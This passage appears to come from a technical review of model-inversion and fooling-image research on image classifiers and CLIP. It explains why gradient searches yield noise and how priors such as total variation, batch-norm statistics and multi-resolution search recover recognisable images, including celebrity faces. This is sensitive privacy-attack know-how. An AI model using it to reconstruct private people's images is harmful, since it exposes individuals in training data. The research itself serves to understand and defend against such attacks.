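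*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP and DINOv3, two widely used image encoders. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a user can classify the picture by finding the class whose reference embedding is most similar. The search started with a white picture and made random single-pixel changes, keeping those that raised the similarity to a chosen ImageNet class. On average, it altered less than 1% of the pixel values. The chosen class ranked first among 1,000 for 94.1% of the CLIP images and 85.8% of the DINOv3 images. With the same number of changes made at random, the rate was 0.1%, which is chance. These scores measure similarity, not softmax confidence, but a search that maximises them can also produce an unrecognisable image.

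The researchers then blended each nearly blank image, step by step, into a real photograph. The similarity often dropped sharply before recovering near the photograph. An attacker who had reached such an image and accepted only improvements could not follow that path to a real picture, because the first steps would make the score worse. (There may be other routes, since the test covered only straight blends.)

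These images also depended heavily on the exact model. Only 0.6% of those made for CLIP worked on DINOv3, and only 0.2% of those made for DINOv3 worked on CLIP. JPEG compression cut the success rate on CLIP from 93.8% to 14.1%. The CPPN images of 2014 had transferred far better between model designs, perhaps because they contained large features such as stitching and buttons, which scattered pixel changes lack. Freiberger (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, had already found single images that score highly on CLIP for many unrelated descriptions at once, though no image could depict them all.

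*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) starts with real pictures and distorts them heavily, using the gradient to keep the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network still labelled every distorted picture correctly with a confidence of about 1.0, while a second network not used in the attack labelled 48.5% correctly. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human and machine recognition, though five is too few to measure it well. Detectors that look for unusually low confidence flagged none of the distorted pictures. An inversion attacker would likewise be unable to use confidence scores to separate good reconstructions from bad ones.

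### The same failure as a failed privacy attack

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) warned that inverting a deep network can lead to "an unrepresented part of the input space", where no training data lie, and that the attacker may mistake a meaningless result for sensitive information. The paper drew on earlier work on adversarial examples. In one case, researchers slightly altered photographs of a school bus, a temple and a dog, among others, and a network labelled them all as ostriches. In another, researchers followed the gradient from a random image to a random-looking one that a network classified as an airplane. Hitaj and colleagues noted that the second procedure is very close to model inversion.

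They also ran the 2015 attack themselves on a convolutional network they had trained on the 60,000 MNIST training digits, using exact gradients instead of numerical estimates. The attack failed to produce clear digits, though they report that it works well on multilayer perceptrons. They judged the images by eye and give no measurements, so the evidence is modest, but it is relevant to a question left open by the CIFAR-10 test by Shokri and colleagues.

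Hitaj and colleagues cite that test as agreeing with theirs, but Shokri and colleagues' explanation for it, the variety within each class, does not fit digits. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* itself points out that all members of an MNIST class are very similar. An average of handwritten 3s still looks like a 3, so an attack that returned the class average should have produced a readable digit. The attack reportedly did so on perceptrons but not on the convolutional network, so the type of network must matter too.

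Hitaj and colleagues contrasted this failure with their own attack, which recovered clear digits from a convolutional network. It trains a generator, using the classifier's responses to make the generated images more like the real ones. They designed it for collaborative learning, in which several people train one network together without showing each other their data, and one of them is the attacker. Hitaj and colleagues believed that the finished network still contained the relevant information and that the gradients had led the inversion search away from it. Their generator's success does not settle this, because the generator learned alongside the classifier during training, while the inversion attack had only the finished network.

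## Why a high score does not require a recognisable image

Bayes' rule, which gave a reason for including a prior in the objective, also explains how a meaningless image can earn a high score. In logarithms, the rule is

log p(c | x) = log p(x | c) + log p(c) − log p(x).

Bayes' rule gives log p(c | x) = log p(x | c) + log p(c) − log p(x), where p(c | x) is the score for class c. On the right, p(x | c) is the probability of drawing exactly the picture x from class c, p(c) is the share of pictures in that class, and p(x) is the probability of drawing x from all classes together. Training fits only the left-hand side. The first and last terms on the right can both be very negative, but the formula subtracts one from the other, so the score can still be close to 1.

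Suppose two classes are equally common, and an image of static has a probability of 10^-900 under the first and 10^-905 under the second. Nobody will ever see this image in either class, but it is 100,000 times more probable under the first, so the correct score for the first class is 1 / (1 + 10^-5), or 99.999%. A portrait with probabilities of 10^-300 and 10^-303 is far more probable under the first class than the static is, yet its correct score is only 99.9%. An attacker who kept the image with the higher score would therefore choose the static, even if the classifier always gave the correct score.

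The same thing happens at each step of a gradient search. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, a 2022 paper on robust training, writes the rule in gradient form, which here amounts to

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x).

Following this gradient makes the image more typical of the class and less typical of images in general. A search can raise the score even by making the image less probable under every class, as long as the probability falls more under the other classes than under the target class.

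Ordinary training does not ensure that the logits encode the missing p(x). *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) treats each logit as the log-probability of the image and the class together, up to a constant, so that the gradient of a logit points towards more probable members of the class. But the cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax scores, which stay the same when the same number is added to every logit, even if that number differs from image to image. Two networks could therefore give identical scores to every image while their logits implied different values of p(x). So maximising the raw logit, as Simonyan and colleagues did, does not guarantee a plausible image.

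Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis for fooling images was much the same. A network that learns only p(c | x) divides the space of possible images among its classes, and the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) gave inversion a probabilistic interpretation and used a generator trained on public data to try to recover varied, realistic images for each class.

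### Many small changes that add up

Bayes' rule describes what a perfect classifier could do. A real network is trained on photographs, so its scores for static depend on how it generalises to inputs unlike its training data.

Suppose a linear classifier takes a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight for the target class is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker adds 0.05 to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.05 from the others. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the target's logit, so together they add 5. If the target started with a score of 1% and the other logits stay the same, its score rises to about 60%. Changes of 0.1 per pixel add 10 to the logit and raise the score to 99.6%.

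Random noise of the same strength, which moves each pixel up or down by 0.05, typically changes the logit by only about 0.05 because the pixels' contributions mostly cancel. This is a hundredth of the change the attacker achieved.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in a logit. If each of n pixels changes by ε and the weights have an average size of m, the logit can change by εmn. An attacker can therefore change the logit more in a larger image, even if the weights shrink as the number of pixels grows. With 100 pixels and weights of 0.1, a change of 0.05 per pixel adds only 0.5 to the logit. With a million pixels and weights of 0.001, the same change per pixel adds 50.

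Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are also linear enough for this to work, because their designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They tested this on MNIST by changing every pixel's value by 0.25 in whichever direction increased the classifier's loss. Softmax regression then misclassified 99.9% of the digits. A maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

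Goodfellow and colleagues also gave the classifiers images of static, and counted an error whenever any class scored above 50%. The maxout network made an error on 98.35% of 10,000 static images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression made an error on 59.8%. About two-thirds of the values in these images lay outside the range from 0 to 1, so they were not valid pictures. The test therefore partly measures how the networks respond to extreme inputs. To reach a chosen class on CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to the static, which succeeded in 75.3% of attempts on average. They concluded that the patterns in the images of Nguyen and colleagues came from the search method, and that a high score did not require those patterns.

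The linear argument applies in full to softmax regression, the only classifier from which Fredrikson and colleagues recovered sharp faces. With 40 people, the scores depend only on 39 independent differences between logits. A picture of 10,304 pixels can therefore change in 10,265 other independent directions without affecting any score, and an attacker could add static along them, within the limits of valid pixel values. MI-Face avoided this because it started from a black picture and moved only along mixtures of face-like templates. If it had started from static, most of the static would have remained. The starting point and update rule therefore acted as a prior, although the objective contained none.

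*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation of adversarial examples. A network built from linear pieces follows one linear formula in each region of the input space, and if the linear explanation is right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the adversarial direction crosses more regions than a random one. This is evidence against treating a network as one fixed linear function near each image. It is weaker evidence against the idea that many small changes add up, since the logit can keep rising while its slope changes from region to region.

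### Confidence far from the training images

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved a related result for a large family of networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network computes one linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row of slopes per class. The units' switching points therefore divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.

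The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical rows of V in any region. Under this assumption, for almost any input x and any ε > 0, scaling x by some factor α > 0 gives some class a score of at least 1 − ε. That class's score tends to 1 as α grows.

The proof follows a straight line from the origin through x. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to one it has left. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some point the line stays in the same one. There, every logit grows or shrinks at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate keeps increasing its lead. If its lead over a single rival grows by 0.1 for each unit of α, another 100 units add 10 to the lead, enough to raise the score from 50% to 99.995%.

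The result covers convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units and the usual kinds of pooling. It does not let the attacker choose the class, and it requires input values that can grow without limit, whereas pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with ordinary networks on four datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

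| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average top score on real test images | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.949 | 0.751 |
| Average top score on noise | 0.463 | 0.720 | 0.825 | 0.614 |
| Average top score after a gradient search near the noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Median factor that takes noise to 99.9% | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Share still above 95% after clipping to valid pixel values | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

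The third row is the most relevant to inversion. In 200 steps, moving each pixel by at most 0.3, the search produced images that scored higher than real photographs but had no visible structure resembling the training data. In the last row, scaled noise usually keeps a high score after clipping, so high scores do not depend on impossible pixel values.

Radial basis function (RBF) networks are an exception, because they base their scores on the distance to stored examples. Hein and colleagues proved that these scores become nearly equal across the classes for inputs far from every stored example. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an RBF network made no errors in their static test, but that such networks generalise poorly, which is one reason developers rarely choose them for photographs.

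Hein and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on high scores for noise and for the highest-scoring points near it. After the gradient search, these networks' average top score on noise was at most 0.162 on all four datasets, and test error changed little. Scaling the input could still produce high scores, but on CIFAR-10 the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. They preferred this training to adding a model of p(x), because other researchers had found that such models can give high probabilities to images unlike their training data. Their concern was reliability, and they did not test whether inverting the retrained networks would give clearer pictures.

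*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to networks that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a point in time. On real and synthetic data, predictions reached their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the observations, so inputs need not be very far from the data to show this behaviour. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that researchers often overstate results of this kind, which concern ReLU networks. The proof does not cover vision transformers such as ViT-B/16, which use other components. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless found ViT-B/16 generally the easiest of their three models to fool, so the ReLU theorem cannot be the whole explanation.

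### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The linear argument explains how small changes can add up, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that look like noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued that many of these patterns do help predict the class.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least some positive number, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still agrees on average after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to each image. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the image can reverse the prediction. Standard training rewards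 only usefulness, so a network will use such features whenever they help.

To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 picture, for example of a dog, and choose a different label, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture almost imperceptibly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Store the altered picture, which still looks like a dog, under the label "cat".
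4. Train a new network on a full set of such pictures, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

When the new labels were random, the new network classified 63.3% of the real test photographs correctly. A network trained normally reached 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so their visible content consistently suggested the wrong label for real photographs. The network still classified 43.7% correctly. It must have learned to do this from the nearly invisible changes, and what it learned also applied to ordinary photographs.

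An unrecognisable inversion result may therefore contain real information about its class that people cannot see, though this is little help to an attacker who wants to know what someone looks like. Such information would help explain why networks with different designs agreed on some of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images far more often than chance.

Some fooling images probably contain no such information. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn anything general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. The nearly blank images that Gupta, Pandya and colleagues made for CLIP look more like bugs, since fewer than 1% of them worked on DINOv3. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues more broadly that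 if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and it disputes that a network can.

### Where the gradient points

Hitaj and colleagues suspected that gradients lead an inversion search away from what the network has learned. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured how far gradients point away from realistic images. Real photographs fill only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all pixel arrangements. A small change to a photograph produces another plausible photograph if it follows this surface. Otherwise, it adds something that photographs do not contain.

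Their alignment score is the length of the part of the gradient that runs along the surface, divided by the gradient's full length. It is 1 if the whole gradient runs along the surface and about √(k/d) for a random direction, where k is the number of dimensions of the surface and d that of the full space. Two ordinary face classifiers, VGG16 and FaceNet, scored about 0.15 and 0.18, barely more than random directions would. Only 2% to 3% of the gradient's squared length therefore lay along the surface. Nobody knows the true surface of photographs, so Peng and colleagues estimated it with a pretrained image model, and the scores depend on how good that estimate is.

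In experiments with attacks that used a generator, the target's confidence score climbed steadily while the gradient's alignment with realistic changes stayed low. The score therefore did not show whether the gradient was pointing towards realistic changes. A pixel-space search does not remove the roughly 97% of the gradient that points elsewhere, and that part accumulates in the image.

Peng and colleagues then retrained a classifier to increase its alignment. They measured attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigned to the right person. Raising alignment from 0.175 to 0.339 increased attack accuracy slightly, from 77.92% to 80.76%, even though the target classifier had become less accurate. At an alignment of 0.406, attack accuracy fell to 69.72%, and Peng and colleagues suggest this was because the classifier had lost too much of its ability to tell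 people apart. These attacks already used a generator, so the experiment does not show how much increasing alignment would help a search over raw pixels.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) used CLIP as a classifier, sampled inputs that it matched to a description such as "a photo of a bedroom", and estimated in how many independent directions they varied. Each input had 150,528 values. By one measure, real photographs varied in about 20 directions and the inputs that CLIP accepted in more than 135,000. By a second measure, the figures were about 45 and at least 3,450. The size of the gap differs widely between the two measures, but on both, the accepted inputs vary in far more directions than photographs do. A string of random letters gave much the same result as a meaningful description, so the size of the accepted set is a poor guide to the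 complexity of the concept.

### A stuck search or too many solutions

Papers on inversion often give two explanations for unrecognisable results together. In *The Secret Revealer*, Jia and colleagues wrote that the search easily gets stuck in local minima once the target has even one hidden layer, and also that an unconstrained search over many dimensions may produce unrealistic images. A local minimum is a point where every small change makes the loss worse, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. If the search is stuck at one, the optimisation has failed, and a stronger optimiser might help. If the search has instead reached a near-perfect score with a meaningless image, the optimisation has succeeded, and the attacker needs extra information about what images look like.

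The final score is the easiest way to tell these explanations apart. A search stuck in a poor local minimum ends with a low score. A researcher who has the private photographs can score them too. If the unrecognisable image scores higher than real photographs of the target, even a perfect optimiser would choose it over them.

Restarting from different random images also helps distinguish a search that gets stuck from one with too many solutions. If the search gets stuck, some runs should end with much better scores than others, and keeping the best run should help. If there are too many solutions, most runs reach almost the same high score with images that look different. Jia and colleagues restarted their own generator-based attack five times per target and kept the result with the lowest classification loss. This protects against a bad run but cannot identify the most faithful of several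 images with near-perfect scores. A better optimiser should produce clearer pictures only if poor optimisation was the problem. In a small test, *Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks* (Basu, Izmailov and Mesterharm, 2019) found that using the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient did not help.

On this evidence, most of the failures on deep networks occur because too many images satisfy the objective. The gradient searches of Nguyen and colleagues reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images, and those of Hein and colleagues reached an average confidence of 1.000 with noise. The 2014 evolutionary search over free ImageNet pixels failed partly because it stopped too early, but the longer version by Gupta and colleagues then ran into the problem of too many solutions.

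The 2015 face experiments are harder to classify. Some searches on the autoencoder network may have reached the step limit before converging. Poor local minima cannot be the problem for softmax regression, because −log p_c is a convex function of the pixels, so every local minimum is also a global one. But convexity does not explain why the faces were recognisable, since the same classifier would give equally high scores to countless noisy images.

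A search can also stall because its score is already too high. The derivative of −log p_c with respect to the target's logit is p_c − 1. At a score of 99.99%, its magnitude is only 0.0001, so the gradient almost disappears and the image stops changing. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) observed this in attacks on face classifiers with certain defences. The searches used a generator, so every candidate was a realistic face. Against an undefended classifier, the target's score rose gradually as the reconstruction moved closer to the private photographs. The score reached its maximum early against the defended classifiers, before the reconstruction had moved much closer to those photographs.

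On faces of people outside the training set, the three defended classifiers gave average top scores between 0.60 and 0.90, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary classifier. The attacker could therefore reach a near-perfect score with a realistic image of the wrong person.

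## Adding only general knowledge of what images look like

An attacker who has a classifier's weights but no example pictures still knows some general facts about photographs. For instance, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and a picture of a dog still shows a dog if the camera moves slightly. Researchers who visualise neural networks have built such facts into pixel-space search as constraints. These remove much of the noise, and the search can then produce recognisable objects, but seldom an identifiable individual.

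### Penalising extreme pixel values

Simonyan and colleagues used an L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared pixel values. They maximised

z_c(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where z_c is the logit of the target class and ‖x‖² is the penalty. They measured pixel values from the average training image, so the penalty pulls the picture towards that average and not towards black.

For a linear classifier, the best image has an exact formula. The logit is w_c · x + b_c, so the gradient of the objective is w_c − 2λx, which is zero at x = w_c / (2λ). The result is the class template, scaled up or down. Static that has no effect on the logit disappears, because it only adds to the penalty. Static that raises the logit remains, so if the template looks like static, the result does too. Simonyan and colleagues obtained understandable pictures from their deep network, but each mixed several aspects of the class's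 appearance.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, replaced the square with the sixth power. A pixel at half the normal limit then adds 1/64 as much to the penalty as one at the limit, instead of a quarter, so the penalty restrains extreme values but has little effect on ordinary contrast. Neither version depends on where the pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of a portrait leaves both penalties unchanged.

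### Total variation

Total variation does depend on the arrangement, because it compares each pixel with its neighbours. Mahendran and Vedaldi write it as

R(x) = Σ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^(β/2),

where x_{i,j} is the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum runs over all pixels. With β = 2, this is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. For a colour picture, they add up the totals for the three channels.

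Three pictures of 3 by 3 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, illustrate the calculation. The checkerboard has the rows 1 0 1, 0 1 0 and 1 0 1. Every row of the ramp is 0, 0.5, 1, and every row of the edge is 0, 0, 1. Each picture has 12 pairs of neighbouring pixels, six horizontal and six vertical. In the checkerboard, all 12 pairs differ by 1, so the total variation with β = 2 is 12. In the ramp, the six horizontal pairs differ by 0.5 and the vertical pairs do not differ, so the total is 6 × 0.5² = 1.5.

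| | Checkerboard | Ramp | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared pixel values | 5 | 3.75 | 3 |
| Total variation, β = 1 | 9.66 | 3 | 3 |
| Total variation, β = 2 | 12 | 1.5 | 3 |

The gap widens in larger pictures. In the earlier linear example, changes of 0.05 to each of 10,000 pixels added 5 to the target's logit. If that picture is 100 by 100 pixels and the changes alternate in sign like a checkerboard, they add about 198 to the total variation of a plain grey image (with β = 2). A smooth ramp from black to white across the whole picture has a total variation of about 1. The penalty is therefore far larger for the faint pattern than for the large, visible change.

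The choice of β affects edges. With β = 1, the penalty is the same for a sharp edge as for a gradual ramp, which suits photographs of objects with clear outlines. *Total Deep Variation for Linear Inverse Problems* traces this form of the penalty to work from 1992 based on the assumption that images consist of patches of constant colour. But when Mahendran and Vedaldi used β = 1 on a convolutional network, the reconstructions contained bright spikes. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges, whose penalty was then twice that of the ramp.

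Mahendran and Vedaldi worked on an easier problem than class inversion. They took a network's 1,000 output values for one photograph and searched for an image with the same outputs. Even with so much information about a single picture, they found several different reconstructions that were practically equivalent to the network. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) then used the same kinds of penalty to maximise a chosen output, which is closer to class inversion.

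### Blurring, shifts and crops

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings. In a large checkerboard of single white (1) and black (0) pixels, averaging the 3 by 3 block around each pixel lowers the white pixels to 5/9 and raises the black ones to 4/9. One pass therefore reduces the contrast from 1 to 1/9, but it leaves a steady brightness ramp unchanged except at its borders. Blurring also removes real detail of the same size as the checkerboard pattern, such as individual hairs.

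A related method filters the gradient instead of the picture. Any image is a sum of waves, and pixel noise consists largely of waves that repeat every few pixels. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside image generators, divides each wave in the gradient by its frequency. A pattern that repeats every 2 pixels then grows 50 times more slowly than one that repeats every 100, so noise takes longer to build up but can still appear. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also suppresses fine noise, by storing the image as a set of waves and searching over their strengths.

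Random shifts move the picture a few pixels in a random direction before each step, so the image has to score well in many positions. In the linear example, suppose the weights alternate in sign from pixel to pixel. A matching pattern adds 5 to the logit, but after a shift of one pixel almost every change falls on a weight of the opposite sign, and the pattern subtracts about 5. Its average effect over the two positions is about zero. A broad patch of light or shade changes little when it moves by one pixel. Random crops and changes of scale similarly remove the advantage of patterns that work only at one exact size.

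### Working from coarse to fine

The search can also start with a tiny image and enlarge it in stages. An image of 28 by 28 pixels is too small to hold fine noise, so the rough layout forms first. *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) combined this with random shifts and two further constraints. One confines the early search to the centre of the image, which stops parts of the object from scattering towards the edges. The other, ColorShift, randomly changes the brightness and contrast of each colour channel, so that a high score cannot depend on exact colours.

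For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, their procedure is:

1. Start with 28 by 28 pixels of random noise.
2. Enlarge the picture to 42 by 42 and surround it with new noise to make 56 by 56.
3. Take 400 gradient steps, shifting the picture at each step and averaging the loss over up to 32 randomly recoloured copies.
4. Repeat the enlarging, padding and optimising until the picture reaches full size, after seven stages.

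Ghiasi and colleagues found that with total variation alone, a small penalty left noise and a large one blurred the picture. Adding ColorShift gave stable results at every penalty setting, even with no penalty. They showed this on a network trained to resist adversarial changes, which makes inversion easier, but the full procedure also worked on ordinary networks.

Other classifiers named the intended class for an average of 77.0% of the pictures generated from ViT B-32, a vision transformer, compared with 35.2% for DeepDream, an earlier method that relies on total variation and an L2 penalty. For ResMLP, a network of a different design, DeepDream did slightly better, with 51.3% against 49.2%. Agreement between classifiers does not prove that people would recognise the pictures, but 77.0% is far above the roughly 20% agreement between AlexNet and GoogLeNet on the fooling images of 2014.

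*Hypersolid* (2026) still uses this recipe to reconstruct images from their embeddings, with five image sizes from 28 to 224 pixels, a total variation penalty and random shifts of up to 32 pixels.

### Statistics stored in the model

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, found a more informative prior inside the classifier. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the values passing through the network on a similar scale. During training, each of these layers records the mean and variance of every channel (the output of one filter). The finished network keeps these numbers and uses them to classify new pictures.

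Their method, DeepInversion, starts with a batch of noise images and adds this penalty to total variation and L2:

R_feature = Σ_l ‖μ_l − m_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l − v_l‖.

μ_l and σ²_l are the channel means and variances that the synthetic batch produces in layer l, and m_l and v_l are the stored values. Suppose a filter responds to speckle and its stored mean is 0.1. If a noisy batch gives a mean of 2.0, the search has to reduce the speckle to lower the penalty. Later layers respond to larger features, so the penalty constrains shapes and textures as well as noise.

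An attacker can compute total variation from the image alone, but DeepInversion needs white-box access to read the stored statistics and to compute the same statistics for the synthetic images. Because the stored statistics summarise the private data, DeepInversion uses more than general knowledge of images, even though the attacker starts with no photographs.

Yin and colleagues inverted a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and asked other ImageNet networks to classify the results. The share assigned to the intended class was:

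| Classifier | DeepInversion images | DeepDream images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the inverted network) | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
| Inception-V3 | 92.7% | 27.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9% | 13.9% |
| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% |

The inverted network assigned every picture from both methods to its intended class, so its classifications could not distinguish the two methods. In another test, Yin and colleagues trained a new network to match the original network's outputs on 140,000 DeepInversion pictures. The new network classified 73.8% of real test photographs correctly, compared with 77.26% for the original. The pictures must therefore have contained a lot of information about the 1,000 classes.

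The images also looked fairly realistic, with water around a catamaran and forest below a volcano. Yin and colleagues noted that colours and backgrounds were too similar across images, often just green for grass or blue for ocean. The stored statistics pool all the classes, so in a face recogniser they would describe the training faces as a group. They could push the search towards faces in general, but the features of one person would still have to come from the target's score.

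### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have no batch-normalisation layers, so an attacker cannot use this penalty on them. In *Sparse Model Inversion*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024) inverted transformers with a classification loss and total variation, and found that recognisable features usually filled only a small part of the picture. The patches they identified as foreground reduced the loss from 10.78 to 0.12, while the background patches reduced it only to 10.69 and so stayed close to the initial noise. Some pictures also included an object's usual surroundings, such as a garden behind a sunflower.

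Hu and colleagues proposed discarding the background patches early to save time. Heo and Choi (2025), in *Patch Rebirth*, found that those patches can become informative if the search continues. In one example, they kept only patches from the top of the picture, which showed nothing recognisable after 2,000 steps but showed a bee after 4,000. Randomly chosen patches also acquired details of the class, but the details were jumbled.

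Heo and Choi then used small sets of these incomplete pictures to train another network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was between 92.5% and 92.8% whether they had kept the patches that the transformer weighted most, those it weighted least, or a random selection. Scattered parts of an image are evidently enough to train a classifier, but they are much less useful to an attacker who wants a portrait, because a likeness also depends on the exact distances between the eyes, nose and mouth.

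Recovering a particular picture from a transformer is also difficult. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) sent signals backwards through ViT-B/16 to reconstruct 185 photographs of pets. With specially trained correction layers, the reconstructions had an average correlation of 0.217 with the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Without those layers, the correlation was −0.038.

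### Pictures from CLIP

CLIP, whose image encoder was one of the models fooled by nearly blank pictures, also has a text encoder. Its developers trained the two together on captioned images, so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. An attacker can therefore search for a picture whose embedding is similar to that of any description, including a person's name.

Without constraints, this search produces unrecognisable images. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a noisy grey image and got mainly noise from ordinary CLIP models. The same kind of model could produce meaningful images when they optimised many altered copies of the image together.

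Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, went further by searching at several resolutions at once. They build the picture from components P_r of different sizes, from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)).

The program enlarges every component to full size, adds them together, and uses the tanh function to keep the result between 0 and 1. Each gradient step changes all the components at once.

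This favours large shapes because each cell of a coarse component adds up the gradients of all the pixels it covers. Ignoring the smoothing from enlargement and the tanh, a cell that covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels receives the sum of 256 pixel gradients. If all the pixels should brighten by the same amount, the sum is 256 times the gradient of one pixel, and the whole block brightens 256 times as much in one step as it would in an ordinary pixel search. If half should brighten and half should darken, as in a checkerboard, the gradients cancel and the cell does not change. The finest component can still produce noise, but broad shapes grow much faster. The formula excludes almost no images, so the prior lies in the path the search takes. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the method works so well.

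Fort and Whitaker's search took 100 steps. Each step used 32 copies of the picture, randomly shifted by up to 56 pixels and with noise added, and averaged the gradients from three CLIP models, although one model was enough. Plain pixel search gave noise-like patterns. Adding the altered copies and extra models introduced some structure, and adding the multiple resolutions produced coherent pictures of subjects such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland. They also had to discourage written text, because the search would otherwise produce pictures with the description spelled out in them. An attacker looking for a named person might similarly get an image of the written name.

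Direct Ascent Synthesis shows that recognisable pictures can be made without a trained generator. Its evidence is mainly example pictures, not a measured rate of recognition by people, but a few clear examples are enough to show this. It does not show that generators are unnecessary for attacking a typical face recogniser, because CLIP learned from far more varied data. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, compared CLIP models trained on 400 million, 15 million and 12 million captioned images, and the models trained on the two smaller collections gave poor pictures. The collections may have differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a good result depends on how much the target model has learned about images in general.

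### Recognisable objects and private faces

Kazemi and colleagues recovered likenesses of individuals using total variation, random changes of position, scale and colour, and three picture sizes from 64 to 224 pixels. They entered the names of celebrities, including Hugh Jackman, and found the results completely recognisable, but they judged this by eye and knew whom to expect. Celebrities also appear in many captioned photographs online, unlike most people in a private face collection. Neither Kazemi and colleagues nor Fort and Whitaker report a test on private faces.

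The constraints contain no information about any individual. Two equally smooth portraits have the same total variation, and a small shift affects both in the same way, so only the classifier can distinguish the right one. As *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) notes for reconstruction from embeddings, the penalties, the starting point and the path of the search only determine which of the matching images is recovered.

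A clear picture may also contain details that are merely typical. Perera, Merlos and colleagues wrote in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (November 2026) that restoring an image from its features alone requires generating plausible details, because the features do not fully determine the image. Such details can come from CLIP itself. Kazemi and colleagues used it to produce 100 pictures for "A successful student in university", and another CLIP model classified 98% of them as men, although the description did not mention gender.

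## Digit and clothing classifiers attacked with and without knowledge of their purpose

An attacker who knows what a classifier is for can use a much narrower prior than smoothness penalties and random shifts. Basu and colleagues attacked small classifiers with and without this knowledge. The attacks that used it produced recognisable digits and garments, but their prior came from pictures of every class the classifiers were trained to identify.

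### The classifiers and the two searches

The targets were two-layer ReLU networks. Basu and colleagues trained one on six of the ten MNIST digits and another on five of the ten classes in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing, shoes and bags. The attacker had white-box access and wanted to find out which classes each network distinguished.

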